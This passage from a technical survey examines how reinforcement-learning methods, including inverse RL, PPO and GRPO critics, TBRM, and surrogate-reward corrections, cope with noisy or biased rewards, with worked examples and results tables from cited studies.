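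Al-Hafez and colleagues also implemented GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods in the same software. The basic version of IQ-Learn did poorly on Walker, Hopper and the humanoid robot Atlas, all tasks in which falling ends the episode. LS-IQ matched or outperformed every other method. IQ-Learn's strong results therefore depend partly on details that the basic formula leaves out, especially the treatment of terminal states.

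Researchers disagree about the best way to compute the value of the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed formula, r/(1 − γ), much less stable than learning the value step by step. *RAPID* (2025), which applies LS-IQ to high-speed drones, reports that the step-by-step method is often unstable when episodes frequently end in a collision or at a goal. The reward may explain the difference. At γ = 0.99, the closed formula multiplies the absorbing state's reward by 100, which magnifies any fluctuation in a discriminator's reward, but LS-IQ's rewards are constant.

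### Demonstrations for language models

For a language model, the demonstrations are written responses, and behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that this training already contains an inverse reinforcement learning method. Without discounting, the fine-tuning objective is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's. The model's scores for the next token act as action values, and each token has the reward

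Q(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The fine-tuned model therefore supplies a reward for every token, without a discriminator or any preference data. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a reward of log π alone would favour short responses, much as ln D favours short episodes. *Beyond Imitation* measures the reward relative to a baseline, so it can be positive or negative, and then maximises it with REINFORCE. A value-based objective thus produces the reward, and a policy-gradient method optimises it. REINFORCE can strengthen any mistakes the model learned from the demonstrations.

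Other methods train the reward separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes an approach, close to that of Ziebart and colleagues, that chooses the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. In practice, this raises the reward for the expert's responses and lowers it for the model's own, while the model learns to write responses that score well.

The size of the discriminator affects which errors are possible. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a small discriminator that receives only a few features of each response. The resulting reward improved models both when it was used to rank their finished responses and when it was used in on-policy training. With so few features, the discriminator is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the demonstrations, and people can inspect what it rewards.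 But it cannot detect faults that the features don't measure, and further training would not fix this.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes the opposite approach for reasoning tasks. Its discriminator is a language model that reasons before deciding which of two answers came from the expert. Reinforcement learning trains both the discriminator and the policy, so the policy can learn reasoning from expert answers without a task-specific verifier. The discriminator can in principle detect subtler faults than a few features could, but its reward keeps changing during training, as in GAIL.

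*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers reward functions as readable computer code. A language model proposes the functions, and an evolutionary search keeps and improves those that best explain the expert's behaviour. The method recovered accurate rewards on simulated robots, grid worlds and phone-control tasks. Because the code is readable, an engineer can find a flaw, such as a term that rewards every extra step, before an agent learns to exploit it. The reward is still not unique, since a shaped reward can also be written as code.

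## Critics and value learning in language-model training

Few studies of language-model training compare policy-gradient methods with value-based ones. Most compare PPO with GRPO, which are both close to pure policy-gradient methods. Their main difference is that PPO trains a critic and GRPO does not. These studies therefore test one part of value-based learning, predicting the return, but not the step of favoring the action with the highest predicted value. So far, a critic seems to help most when each update uses few responses. Whether it reduces reward errors or passes them on depends on the kind of error and how the critic is trained.

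### Why many methods omit the critic

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why methods without a critic have become the default. First, a language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, so the average reward of several responses provides an easily computed baseline, whereas a robot cannot so easily return to exactly the same state. Second, the critic is typically another network as large as the policy, which doubles the memory needed.

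A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it is already a policy. A value-based method has to derive action values from it, which takes extra design work. PPO avoids this because its critic only estimates V, the expected return from the text so far, and never chooses a token.

### How one final reward reaches every token

The evaluator usually scores only the finished response, so the algorithm must turn one number, R, into an advantage for each of hundreds or thousands of tokens. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the response's reward normalised within its group. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the temporal-difference errors δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) from the current token to the end of the response:

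Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The reward rₜ is 0 for every token except the last, where it is R, and γ is usually 1. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave Aₜ = R − V(sₜ), so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0, each token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), except for the last token, whose advantage is R − V(sₜ).

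An error in the evaluator's score enters the last δ and reaches a token k places earlier with weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, a token ten places from the end receives 60% of the error, and one a hundred places away receives 0.6%. GRPO passes the same error to every token in the response.

Suppose a correct response has four tokens, and the second is the decisive step. The critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The evaluator should return 1 but returns 0. The table shows how each token's advantage changes. For simplicity, the GRPO column uses a fixed group mean of 0.5 and omits the division by the standard deviation.

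| Token | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| 2 (decisive) | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.43 → 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.10 → −0.90 | 0.05 → −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 → −0.50 | 0.10 → −0.90 | 0.10 → −0.90 |

PPO with λ = 0.5 raises the decisive token's probability despite the false rejection, because the critic's value estimate rises after that token. GRPO and PPO with λ = 1 both penalise the token.

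This protection depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic learns from the same faulty rewards. If a verifier flips verdicts at random, the critic averages the errors over many responses. Its predictions approach the false-positive rate plus J times the true chance of success, so good steps still raise them as long as J is positive. But the critic also learns repeatable errors. If an evaluator overrates long responses, the predicted value rises whenever a token makes a long response more likely, and that token gets a positive advantage.

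At λ = 1, no critic can correct a repeatable error, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. A critic can counteract such an error only if λ is below 1 and the critic's predictions differ from the rewards it was trained on.

### A critic designed to resist noise

In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue that a strong critic can compensate for errors in the reward. Their method is PPO with two changes to the critic.

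The critic compresses the text into a random vector, then predicts the return from that vector alone. A penalty pulls the vector's distribution towards a standard normal distribution, which discourages the critic from keeping details that do not help predict the return. This design is an information bottleneck. The critic also predicts the next token, using a frozen language-model output layer. Extra loss terms train it to make these predictions more confident and more accurate on the roughly 80% of tokens where they are least certain. This is meant to tie the critic's internal representation to the meaning of the text.

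The bottleneck should help against random noise, which no detail of the text predicts. It should help less against exploitable errors. For example, if the evaluator gives higher rewards to long responses, length predicts the reward, so training encourages the critic to retain information about length.

Zhu and colleagues tested VRPO on conversations from a phone assistant made by the company Honor. They trained a reward model on 36,000 labelled examples and used it to train a Qwen3-8B policy on 80,000 further conversations. GPT-4o then graded the policy on whether it completed the task, dealt with the details of the request and responded coherently. The table shows the average of the three scores as a percentage.

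| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, changes applied to reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| 150 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Last | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 83.8 |

PPO, which also has a critic, collapsed too, though later than GRPO. The result therefore favours VRPO's way of training the critic more than critics in general. VRPO finished 2 points below where it started. Its best score came at step 50, when ordinary PPO was just as good, so VRPO would have offered no benefit if both runs had stopped there. Its advantage was that it could train for much longer without collapsing.

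Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to response length. Responses grew sharply under PPO and GRPO, while VRPO kept their average length at 94 to 95. PPO also tended to assign higher advantages towards the end of a response, which encourages the model to continue. The reward model apparently had an exploitable bias towards long responses.

It is less clear how VRPO avoided exploiting that error. Its critic may have ignored length, or the extra loss terms may have slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence or equal learned reward, as Gao and colleagues did for PPO and best-of-n sampling, would help distinguish these explanations.

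The dialogue data were private, although Zhu and colleagues say they are preparing a release. The main results depend on scores from a model judge, GPT-4o. To check those scores, four people graded 1,110 examples with the same rubric. Their average score was 4.53 out of 5, and GPT-4o's was 4.51. Similar averages don't show that GPT-4o and the people agreed on individual conversations. Because the scores were so high, the check also provides little evidence of how GPT-4o grades the output of a collapsed model.

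### The same critic on mathematics and science

A second set of experiments used public benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues used a model's own most common answer to each training question as the answer key, so any wrong answers in the key stayed there throughout training. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Reinforce++ is another method without a critic, and it normalises advantages over the whole batch.

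| Method | Critic | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | No | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| Reinforce++ | No | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | 23.7 | 36.6 |
| PPO | Yes | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| VRPO | Yes | 25.1 | 38.1 |

Dr. GRPO beat PPO with both models, so GRPO's poor result on the weaker model may have more to do with normalisation than with the missing critic. VRPO had the highest average in both columns, but its whole lead over Dr. GRPO on the weaker model comes from AIME24, where the 10-point gap amounts to three of the competition's 30 questions. The two methods tie on the other six benchmarks.

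### Predicting a range of returns

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic's single prediction with a distribution. The critic predicts a series of quantiles, such as the return that 10% of continuations would fall below, and averages the predictions of several output heads. GAE then runs on each quantile separately, and the policy uses the mean of the resulting advantages.

Extra loss terms narrow the distribution's lower tail to reduce the effect of wrongly low rewards, and widen the upper tail to preserve exploration. This suits an evaluator whose errors are mostly rejections of good responses. If its errors are mostly acceptances of bad responses, they are in the upper tail, which the method widens.

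GAE is linear in the values, so the mean advantage is the same as if the critic had predicted only the mean of its distribution. The shape of the distribution's tails can affect the policy only by changing what the critic learns.

On the Honor dialogue data, DVPO scored 86.8%, up from 86.3% before training. PPO scored 85.2%, Reinforce++ 83.9%, Dr. GRPO 56.4% and GRPO 28.8%. PPO did not collapse here, although it did on the same dataset in the VRPO experiment. The difference could come from when each experiment scored its models, since PPO's score in the VRPO experiment ranged from 88% to 40% depending on the training step. Reinforce++, which has no critic, also avoided collapse, so a critic is not necessary to avoid collapse with this reward model.

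### How a critic can fail

GRPO does not bootstrap, so a wrong value estimate cannot bias its advantages. It also has no critic that could fail to learn. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) describe two such failures in *EasyPPO*, although they recommend repairing the critic instead of dropping it. They used λ = 1, so both failures come from fitting the critic to observed returns, not from bootstrapping.

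Responses cut off by the length limit can have misleading rewards, so designers often exclude them from training. If they exclude them for both the policy and the critic, training maximises the average reward of finished responses only. Suppose unfinished responses receive zero reward. A policy that finishes 90% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5 has an overall average of 0.45, while one that finishes 20% with an average of 0.8 has an overall average of only 0.16, yet training would prefer the second. When Zhou and colleagues excluded unfinished responses from the training of both networks on a coding task, the reward for finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Keeping unfinished responses in the critic's training data made PPO more stable, but did not solve the problem completely.

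The other failure comes from prompts whose returns vary by different amounts. For a critic with a linear output layer, the average squared size of the gradient from one prompt is proportional to

(prediction error)² + variance of the return

If the critic's prediction is off by 0.1 and the return has a standard deviation of 1, the noise contributes 100 times as much to the squared error as the mistake the critic needs to correct. A few prompts with returns this noisy can dominate a batch. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which leaves the best prediction for each prompt unchanged. They also split the critic's batch into four parts and limit the gradient from each part, so an extreme value affects fewer of the other responses.

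EasyPPO combines these changes. At its best checkpoint, it scored 1.9 points higher than PPO on open-ended coding, 1.5 points higher on AIME24 and 3.7 points higher on questions that required searching for information. It was the only method that did not collapse on any of the three tasks. The main comparison used one run per method and task. In a repeat with three runs on the coding task, EasyPPO never collapsed, and PPO with only the filtering change collapsed twice. All the methods had critics, so the experiment does not show whether GRPO would have been more stable.

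The noise in these returns came from the policy's randomness and from unfinished responses. Random evaluator errors would also increase the return's variance. Prompts that a judge scores inconsistently would therefore dominate the critic's training, an effect that EasyPPO's weighting should limit. The weighting would not remove a repeatable error, which shifts the average return that the critic learns.

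### The critic's advantage depends on batch size

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of PPO and GRPO in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they used the same policy objective and the same batch size (the number of responses per update) for both methods. Across runs, they varied the batch size, the task and how much PPO relied on its critic.

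The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics questions for Qwen2.5-3B, and computer terminal tasks for Qwen3.5-4B. In the control problems, an agent swings up a pendulum or makes a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) run, and every episode lasts 5, 25 or 200 steps. Wei and colleagues adjusted λ to response length so that in long responses the final reward had a chosen minimum weight in the first token's advantage. The table's column headings give this weight. Each entry gives the method that led at the largest batch size, or a tie. Where GRPO led, the entry also gives the batch size from which it stayed ahead.

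| Task | Weight near 0 (strong reliance on critic) | Weight 14% | Weight 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO, 256 | GRPO, 1,024 | GRPO, 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO, 65,536 | Tie | Tie |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO, 16 | GRPO, 16 | GRPO, 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO, 4,096 | Tie | PPO |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie | PPO | PPO |
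| Mathematics | GRPO, 1,024 | Tie | Tie |
| Terminal | Not tested | Tie | Tie |

PPO usually led at small batch sizes. On mathematics, the best version of PPO scored 43.0% with four responses per update, and GRPO scored 40.3%. With 4,096 responses, they scored 48.2% and 48.1%, respectively. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied with 2,048. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer, and at every episode length it did worse relative to PPO on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum.

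The amount of computing the critic needs also matters. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. PPO's critics could see information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer, although on mathematics a critic without this information did almost as well.

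De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, found a similar advantage for critics. PPO outperformed every version without a critic on four of five standard control tasks, the exception being CartPole, a short balancing task. They ran GRPO with only eight episodes per update, and Wei and colleagues' results would also favour PPO on long tasks at that batch size. PPO also had a different discount factor and updated more often, so the critic may not account for the whole gap.

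### Alignment and noise in the gradient

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover with two properties of each method's gradient. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so a perfect direction has c = 1. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

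c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers PPO's alignment, but the critic can also reduce its noise scale. If PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, and leads at small batch sizes, GRPO overtakes it at

B* = (c²ₚνɢ − c²ɢνₚ) / (c²ɢ − c²ₚ)

where the subscripts P and G stand for PPO and GRPO. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has 1 and 1,000. The crossover is then at (0.64 × 1,000 − 1 × 100) / (1 − 0.64) = 1,500 responses.

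| Batch size | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Wei and colleagues measured these quantities on the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. On HalfCheetah, the formula's typical error was 0.003. PPO always had the lower alignment there, and the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 steps to 4,032 with 200, which fits its need for larger batches on longer tasks. They did not test this explanation on the language models' gradients, where reused data and a more complex optimiser weaken the link to performance.

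The study did not deliberately corrupt any rewards, so any conclusions about noisy evaluators are inferred from its results. Suppose a verifier flips verdicts at random with J = 0.5. The average gradient halves, and if its variance stays about the same, the noise scale rises fourfold. If this happens to both methods in the example above, the crossover moves from 1,500 to 6,000 responses, so the critic remains useful for longer. But the noise could also make the critic less accurate. If PPO's alignment also fell to 0.5, GRPO would overtake it at 800 responses.

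If the learned reward has a repeatable error, both methods estimate the gradient of the wrong reward. A larger batch then brings GRPO's estimate closer to that gradient rather than to the gradient of the true reward.

### Training a language model as a Q-function

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, present a value-based method, TBRM, that needs no separate critic. It treats the language model's raw score for each token, the logit, as the token's soft action value. The state's value V and the policy follow from these scores, as in IQ-Learn. Training repeats these steps:

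1. The current model writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a checker gives each response a reward R.
2. The program computes how much more or less likely the response is under the current model than under the frozen reference model, as a difference in log-probability, D.
3. It calculates the residual V(s₁) + D − R/τ, where s₁ is the prompt and τ is the strength of the KL penalty.
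4. It updates the model to reduce the square of the residual.

The residual comes from summing soft Q-learning's consistency condition over every token in the response. The intermediate state values cancel, so the method needs only the final reward and uses no bootstrapped targets. Under the optimal policy for the KL-penalised reward, the residual is zero for every response.

For example, let τ = 0.1, V(s₁) = 4 and D = 0. A correct response (R = 1) has a residual of −6 and a wrong one (R = 0) has a residual of 4, so the update raises the probability of the correct response with weight 6 and lowers that of the wrong one with weight 4. REINFORCE would use the same weights for a reward of R/τ and a baseline of 4. On fresh responses, TBRM's update is therefore a policy gradient with a learned baseline and a KL penalty, plus a term that trains the baseline. Schulman and colleagues derived a similar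 link between soft Q-learning and policy gradients.

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The table shows their average results on six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
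| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM scores about one point higher on average, but not on every benchmark. Three of the six benchmarks used one response per problem, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of a better algorithm. TBRM's advantage in efficiency is clearer. With one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and trained about 1.3 times as fast.

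Yuan and colleagues also prove that TBRM can approach the best KL-penalised policy using responses from other models, provided that those responses cover what the trained policy might generate and that the model can represent the optimal Q-function. Their experiments do not test this, because the algorithm sampled fresh responses from the current model.

### What value-based training might do with a noisy reward

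None of the experiments covered so far tested TBRM, or any other method that uses a language model's logits as action values, with deliberately corrupted rewards. The closest is the VIMPO experiment, in which flipped rewards reached the policy through a value loss. Yang and colleagues' survey lists VRPO and DVPO as responses to noisy rewards, but both are versions of PPO.

Judging from TBRM's formula, random noise would probably affect it much as it affects REINFORCE. The reward enters the update only as part of a multiplier, so noise with mean zero cancels on average. No target contains a maximum over noisy estimates, so maximisation bias should not arise in the usual way. A version of soft Q-learning that updates each token separately would be more prone to this bias, because its targets include log Σ exp of the next token's noisy values, which tends to be too high for the same reason as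 a maximum.

Reusing old responses would also risk repeating a judge's random mistakes if the program stored each verdict and never had the response judged again.

Yang and colleagues describe other value-based designs that leave the language model unchanged and train a separate value network. Q♯ and ILQL, for example, add the network's estimates to the model's logits during generation. The researchers also identify a gap between these methods and PPO-style critics, having found no language-model method that trains the policy as SAC does, by following the gradient of the critic's action values. Backpropagating through a critic as large as a language model is computationally demanding, and existing versions of SAC for discrete actions are designed for far fewer choices than a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues also call for systematic comparisons of policy-gradient,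 actor-critic and value-based methods across task and reward types.

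## Correcting the reward signal

Double Q-learning and VRPO change how an agent learns from a faulty reward. Other methods try to correct the reward, or the preference labels used to train it, before the agent learns from it. Such a correction could work with both policy-gradient and value-based methods, but researchers have rarely tested the same correction with both on the same task.

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Policy-gradient tests | Value-based tests |
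|---|---|---|---|
| Convert each reward using known error rates | Average error from constant flip rates | PPO, GRPO | Q-learning, DQN |
| Replace each reward with the most likely one for similar behaviour | Random errors, while the true reward is still the most common | PPO | DQN |
| Filter or flip suspect preference labels | Scattered wrong labels | None | SAC |
| Change the loss that trains the policy | None, though it may limit their effect | A2C, PPO | Does not apply |

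### The surrogate reward

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that the evaluator confuses reward levels at fixed rates. A confusion matrix C holds these rates, with a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one. The entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward Rⱼ appears as Rₖ. If C has an inverse, the agent can replace each observed reward with a surrogate from the list

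R̂ = C⁻¹R

where R lists the possible rewards. The surrogate equals the true reward on average.

Suppose the evaluator turns 10% of good rewards (1) into bad ones (0) and 20% of bad rewards into good ones. With two levels, the formula reduces to

surrogate = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

Here J is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. Both averages come out right:

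- True reward 1: 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1
- True reward 0: 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct action values under the usual conditions. The surrogate's remaining error has mean zero, so the REINFORCE gradient is also correct on average.

They also bound the number of samples needed by phased Q-learning, a simplified version that samples every action equally often before each update. The bound is proportional to

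|S||A|T / (ε²(1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(|S||A|T/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of updates, ε is the permitted loss in value and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With two reward levels, the determinant det(C) equals J. The noise therefore multiplies the bound by 1/J², which is about 2 at J = 0.7 and 100 at J = 0.1.

The agent needs more samples to tell two actions apart because the rewards are noisy, and correcting the rewards doesn't change how many it needs. Dividing by J widens the average gap between good and bad rewards from 0.7 to 1, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor.

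### When the correction changes what the agent learns

In a single decision with two reward levels and a positive J, the correction doesn't change which action has the higher average reward. It matters more when episodes vary in length, because false positives then add reward at every step, much as GAIL's reward does.

Suppose a robot earns a true reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. With the error rates above, it receives an average of 0.9 at the goal and 0.2 at every other step. Without discounting, reaching the goal in ten steps earns an expected total of 9 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.7, while wandering for 100 steps without reaching it earns 20. With surrogate rewards, the expected totals are 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for wandering.

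REINFORCE and Q-learning would both learn to wander if trained on the uncorrected reward, because both maximise the same return. A baseline does not help REINFORCE, because it subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, while the extra reward depends on how long each action keeps the episode going. A language model that receives one reward per response avoids the problem, since every response gets the offset exactly once.

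With three or more reward levels, errors can reverse the ranking of two actions even in a single decision. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10, and a faulty sensor reports a 10 as 0 60% of the time. An action worth 10 then averages 4 and looks worse than an action worth 5. The surrogate for an observed 10 is 25, which brings the average back to 10.

### Tests on CartPole and Atari

Wang and colleagues tested five algorithms on CartPole, where the true reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls or the episode reaches 200 steps. They added noise that changed some of these rewards to −1. SARSA resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. Dueling DQN estimates state values and advantages separately, and the cross-entropy method searches over policies without learning action values. The table gives average scores.

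| Algorithm | 10% noise | 30% noise | 70% noise | 70% noise, corrected with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 | 56.6 | 172.1 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 | 12.6 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 | 17.2 | 189.3 |
| Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 168.6 | 11.8 | 191.3 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98.1 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 83.0 |

At 70% noise, the average observed reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so the best policy under the noisy reward is to let the pole fall immediately. DQN probably scored 17.2 because it learned this reversed task well, and Q-learning's higher score of 56.6 is not evidence that it is more robust. At 30% noise, the average is still +0.4, so the lower scores there reflect slower or less stable learning.

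Averaging alone cannot correct a reversed reward. At 70% noise, DQN scored 15.6 when Wang and colleagues smoothed the rewards without correcting them, and 195.9 when they did both.

To estimate the error rates, the algorithm collects repeated rewards for each state-action pair, treats the most common one as true and counts how often the others appear. This works only if the true reward is deterministic. It should also fail once more than half of the rewards are wrong, because the most common reward is then wrong. The published procedure therefore doesn't explain the good results at 70% noise.

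Wang and colleagues also tested PPO on seven Atari games and reported average scores for five of them. Without correction, PPO's score fell from 1,709 at 10% noise to 492 at 70% on Ms. Pac-Man, and from 849 to 0 on Seaquest. Surrogate rewards based on the known error rates raised the score in four of the five games at 10% noise and in all five at 30% and 70%. Wang and colleagues did not test PPO and DQN on the same task, so their results show that the correction can help both algorithms but not which one tolerates noise better.

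### Why the correction cancels in GRPO

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which undoes any correction that shifts and rescales all the rewards equally, so the noise does as much damage as it would without the correction. For example, if a checker accepts one response in a group of four, the corrected rewards 1.143, −0.286, −0.286 and −0.286 give the same advantages as the raw rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

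El Mansouri and colleagues confirmed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.4% without noise. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, it scored 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it.

They propose two solutions. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The other is to estimate what the variance would have been without noise and normalise with that:

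true variance ≈ variance of surrogates − [m·n(1 − n) + (1 − m)·f(1 − f)] / J²

Here m is the group's mean surrogate, n is the false-negative rate and f is the false-positive rate. This version scored 77.9% in the same test. The variance estimate is correct on average but unreliable in small groups. When both error rates are 20%, a group of eight with one rejected response gives an estimate of −0.10, so a practical version needs a lower limit on the estimate.

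The next table shows percentage accuracy with Dr. GRPO on the same benchmark before and after correction. The last two rows use real reward models, whose scores El Mansouri and colleagues converted to yes-or-no verdicts.

| Source of rewards | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Random flips | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| Random flips | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
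| Random flips | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |

The gains are consistent, but they probably come from rescaling the rewards rather than from removing errors. Dr. GRPO already cancels the offset by subtracting the group mean, so the correction only multiplies the rewards by 1/J. Multiplying the KL penalty by J and the learning rate by 1/J would have the same effect. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit by tuning these two settings, without knowing the error rates.

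This matters most for the two reward models, because a frozen model repeats its mistakes. After the correction, a wrong answer that the reward model accepts still gets the same reward as a right one, so the gains don't show that the policy stopped learning from those mistakes. Llama's scores of 71.0% and 68.5% with corrected random flips are also odd, since the corrected gradient should match the noise-free one on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but run-to-run variation could also explain the scores.

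### A calibrated judge for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, and most programs give no signal that a task is finished. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to judge whether the task was complete. The model received the instruction and the final screenshot and returned a yes-or-no verdict.

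They wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. They trained the agent with PPO on two-thirds of the tasks and used the rest, with true success labels, to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system. The agent then learned from the surrogate reward (verdict − false-positive rate) / J. The table gives percentage success rates on three outside benchmarks.

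| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model for all systems, corrected | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| One model per system, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| One model per system, corrected | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The corrected reward did better in all six comparisons, but it is less clear why. In a model trained for one operating system, every verdict gets the same shift and scaling, so the correction should do little beyond changing the size of the updates. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a transformation leaves policy gradients unchanged in expectation, though it can affect PPO's stability. The correction should have more effect in a single model trained for all three systems, because it can balance rewards from a strict judge against those from a lenient one. Yet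 that model gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points, while the separate models gained 1.4 to 8.5. Sumyk and Kosovan give no confidence intervals, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

### Learning the errors during training

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) drops the assumption that the designer knows the error rates or can count repeated rewards. Its method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a network to predict, from the state, action and next state, how likely the observed reward is to fall in each. It then moves each observed reward into the most likely interval. If the reward is 5.3 but similar behaviour usually earns between 2 and 3, the agent receives 2.3.

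The general version also works out the number of intervals. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and looks for the point where adding more stops raising the prediction loss.

On four simulated robot tasks with PPO, this general version scored within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 combinations of task and noise. The strongest earlier method, which predicts the average observed reward, did so in 12. The advantage depends on the true reward being more common than any particular wrong one. With 70% of rewards wrong on HalfCheetah, the method scored 2,054 when the errors were spread over 16 intervals and 540 when they were spread over six. Ordinary PPO scored 165 and −99, respectively.

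The surrogate reward performed worse in these tests than in Wang and colleagues' own. Over 50 runs on CartPole with 10% noise, DQN averaged 394 without correction and 264 with surrogates based on the true error rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because the surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so it cannot use rewards from similar behaviour, and because its performance is sensitive to an extra scaling parameter.

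Chen and colleagues also combined their method with DQN on CartPole and with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, on Pendulum. It helped at most noise levels, so it can work with both families, but again each algorithm was tested on a different task. The method can't correct a repeatable error, because the wrong reward is then the most common one for that behaviour. It could also erase a real but rare reward, such as an occasional jackpot.

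### Filtering and flipping preference labels

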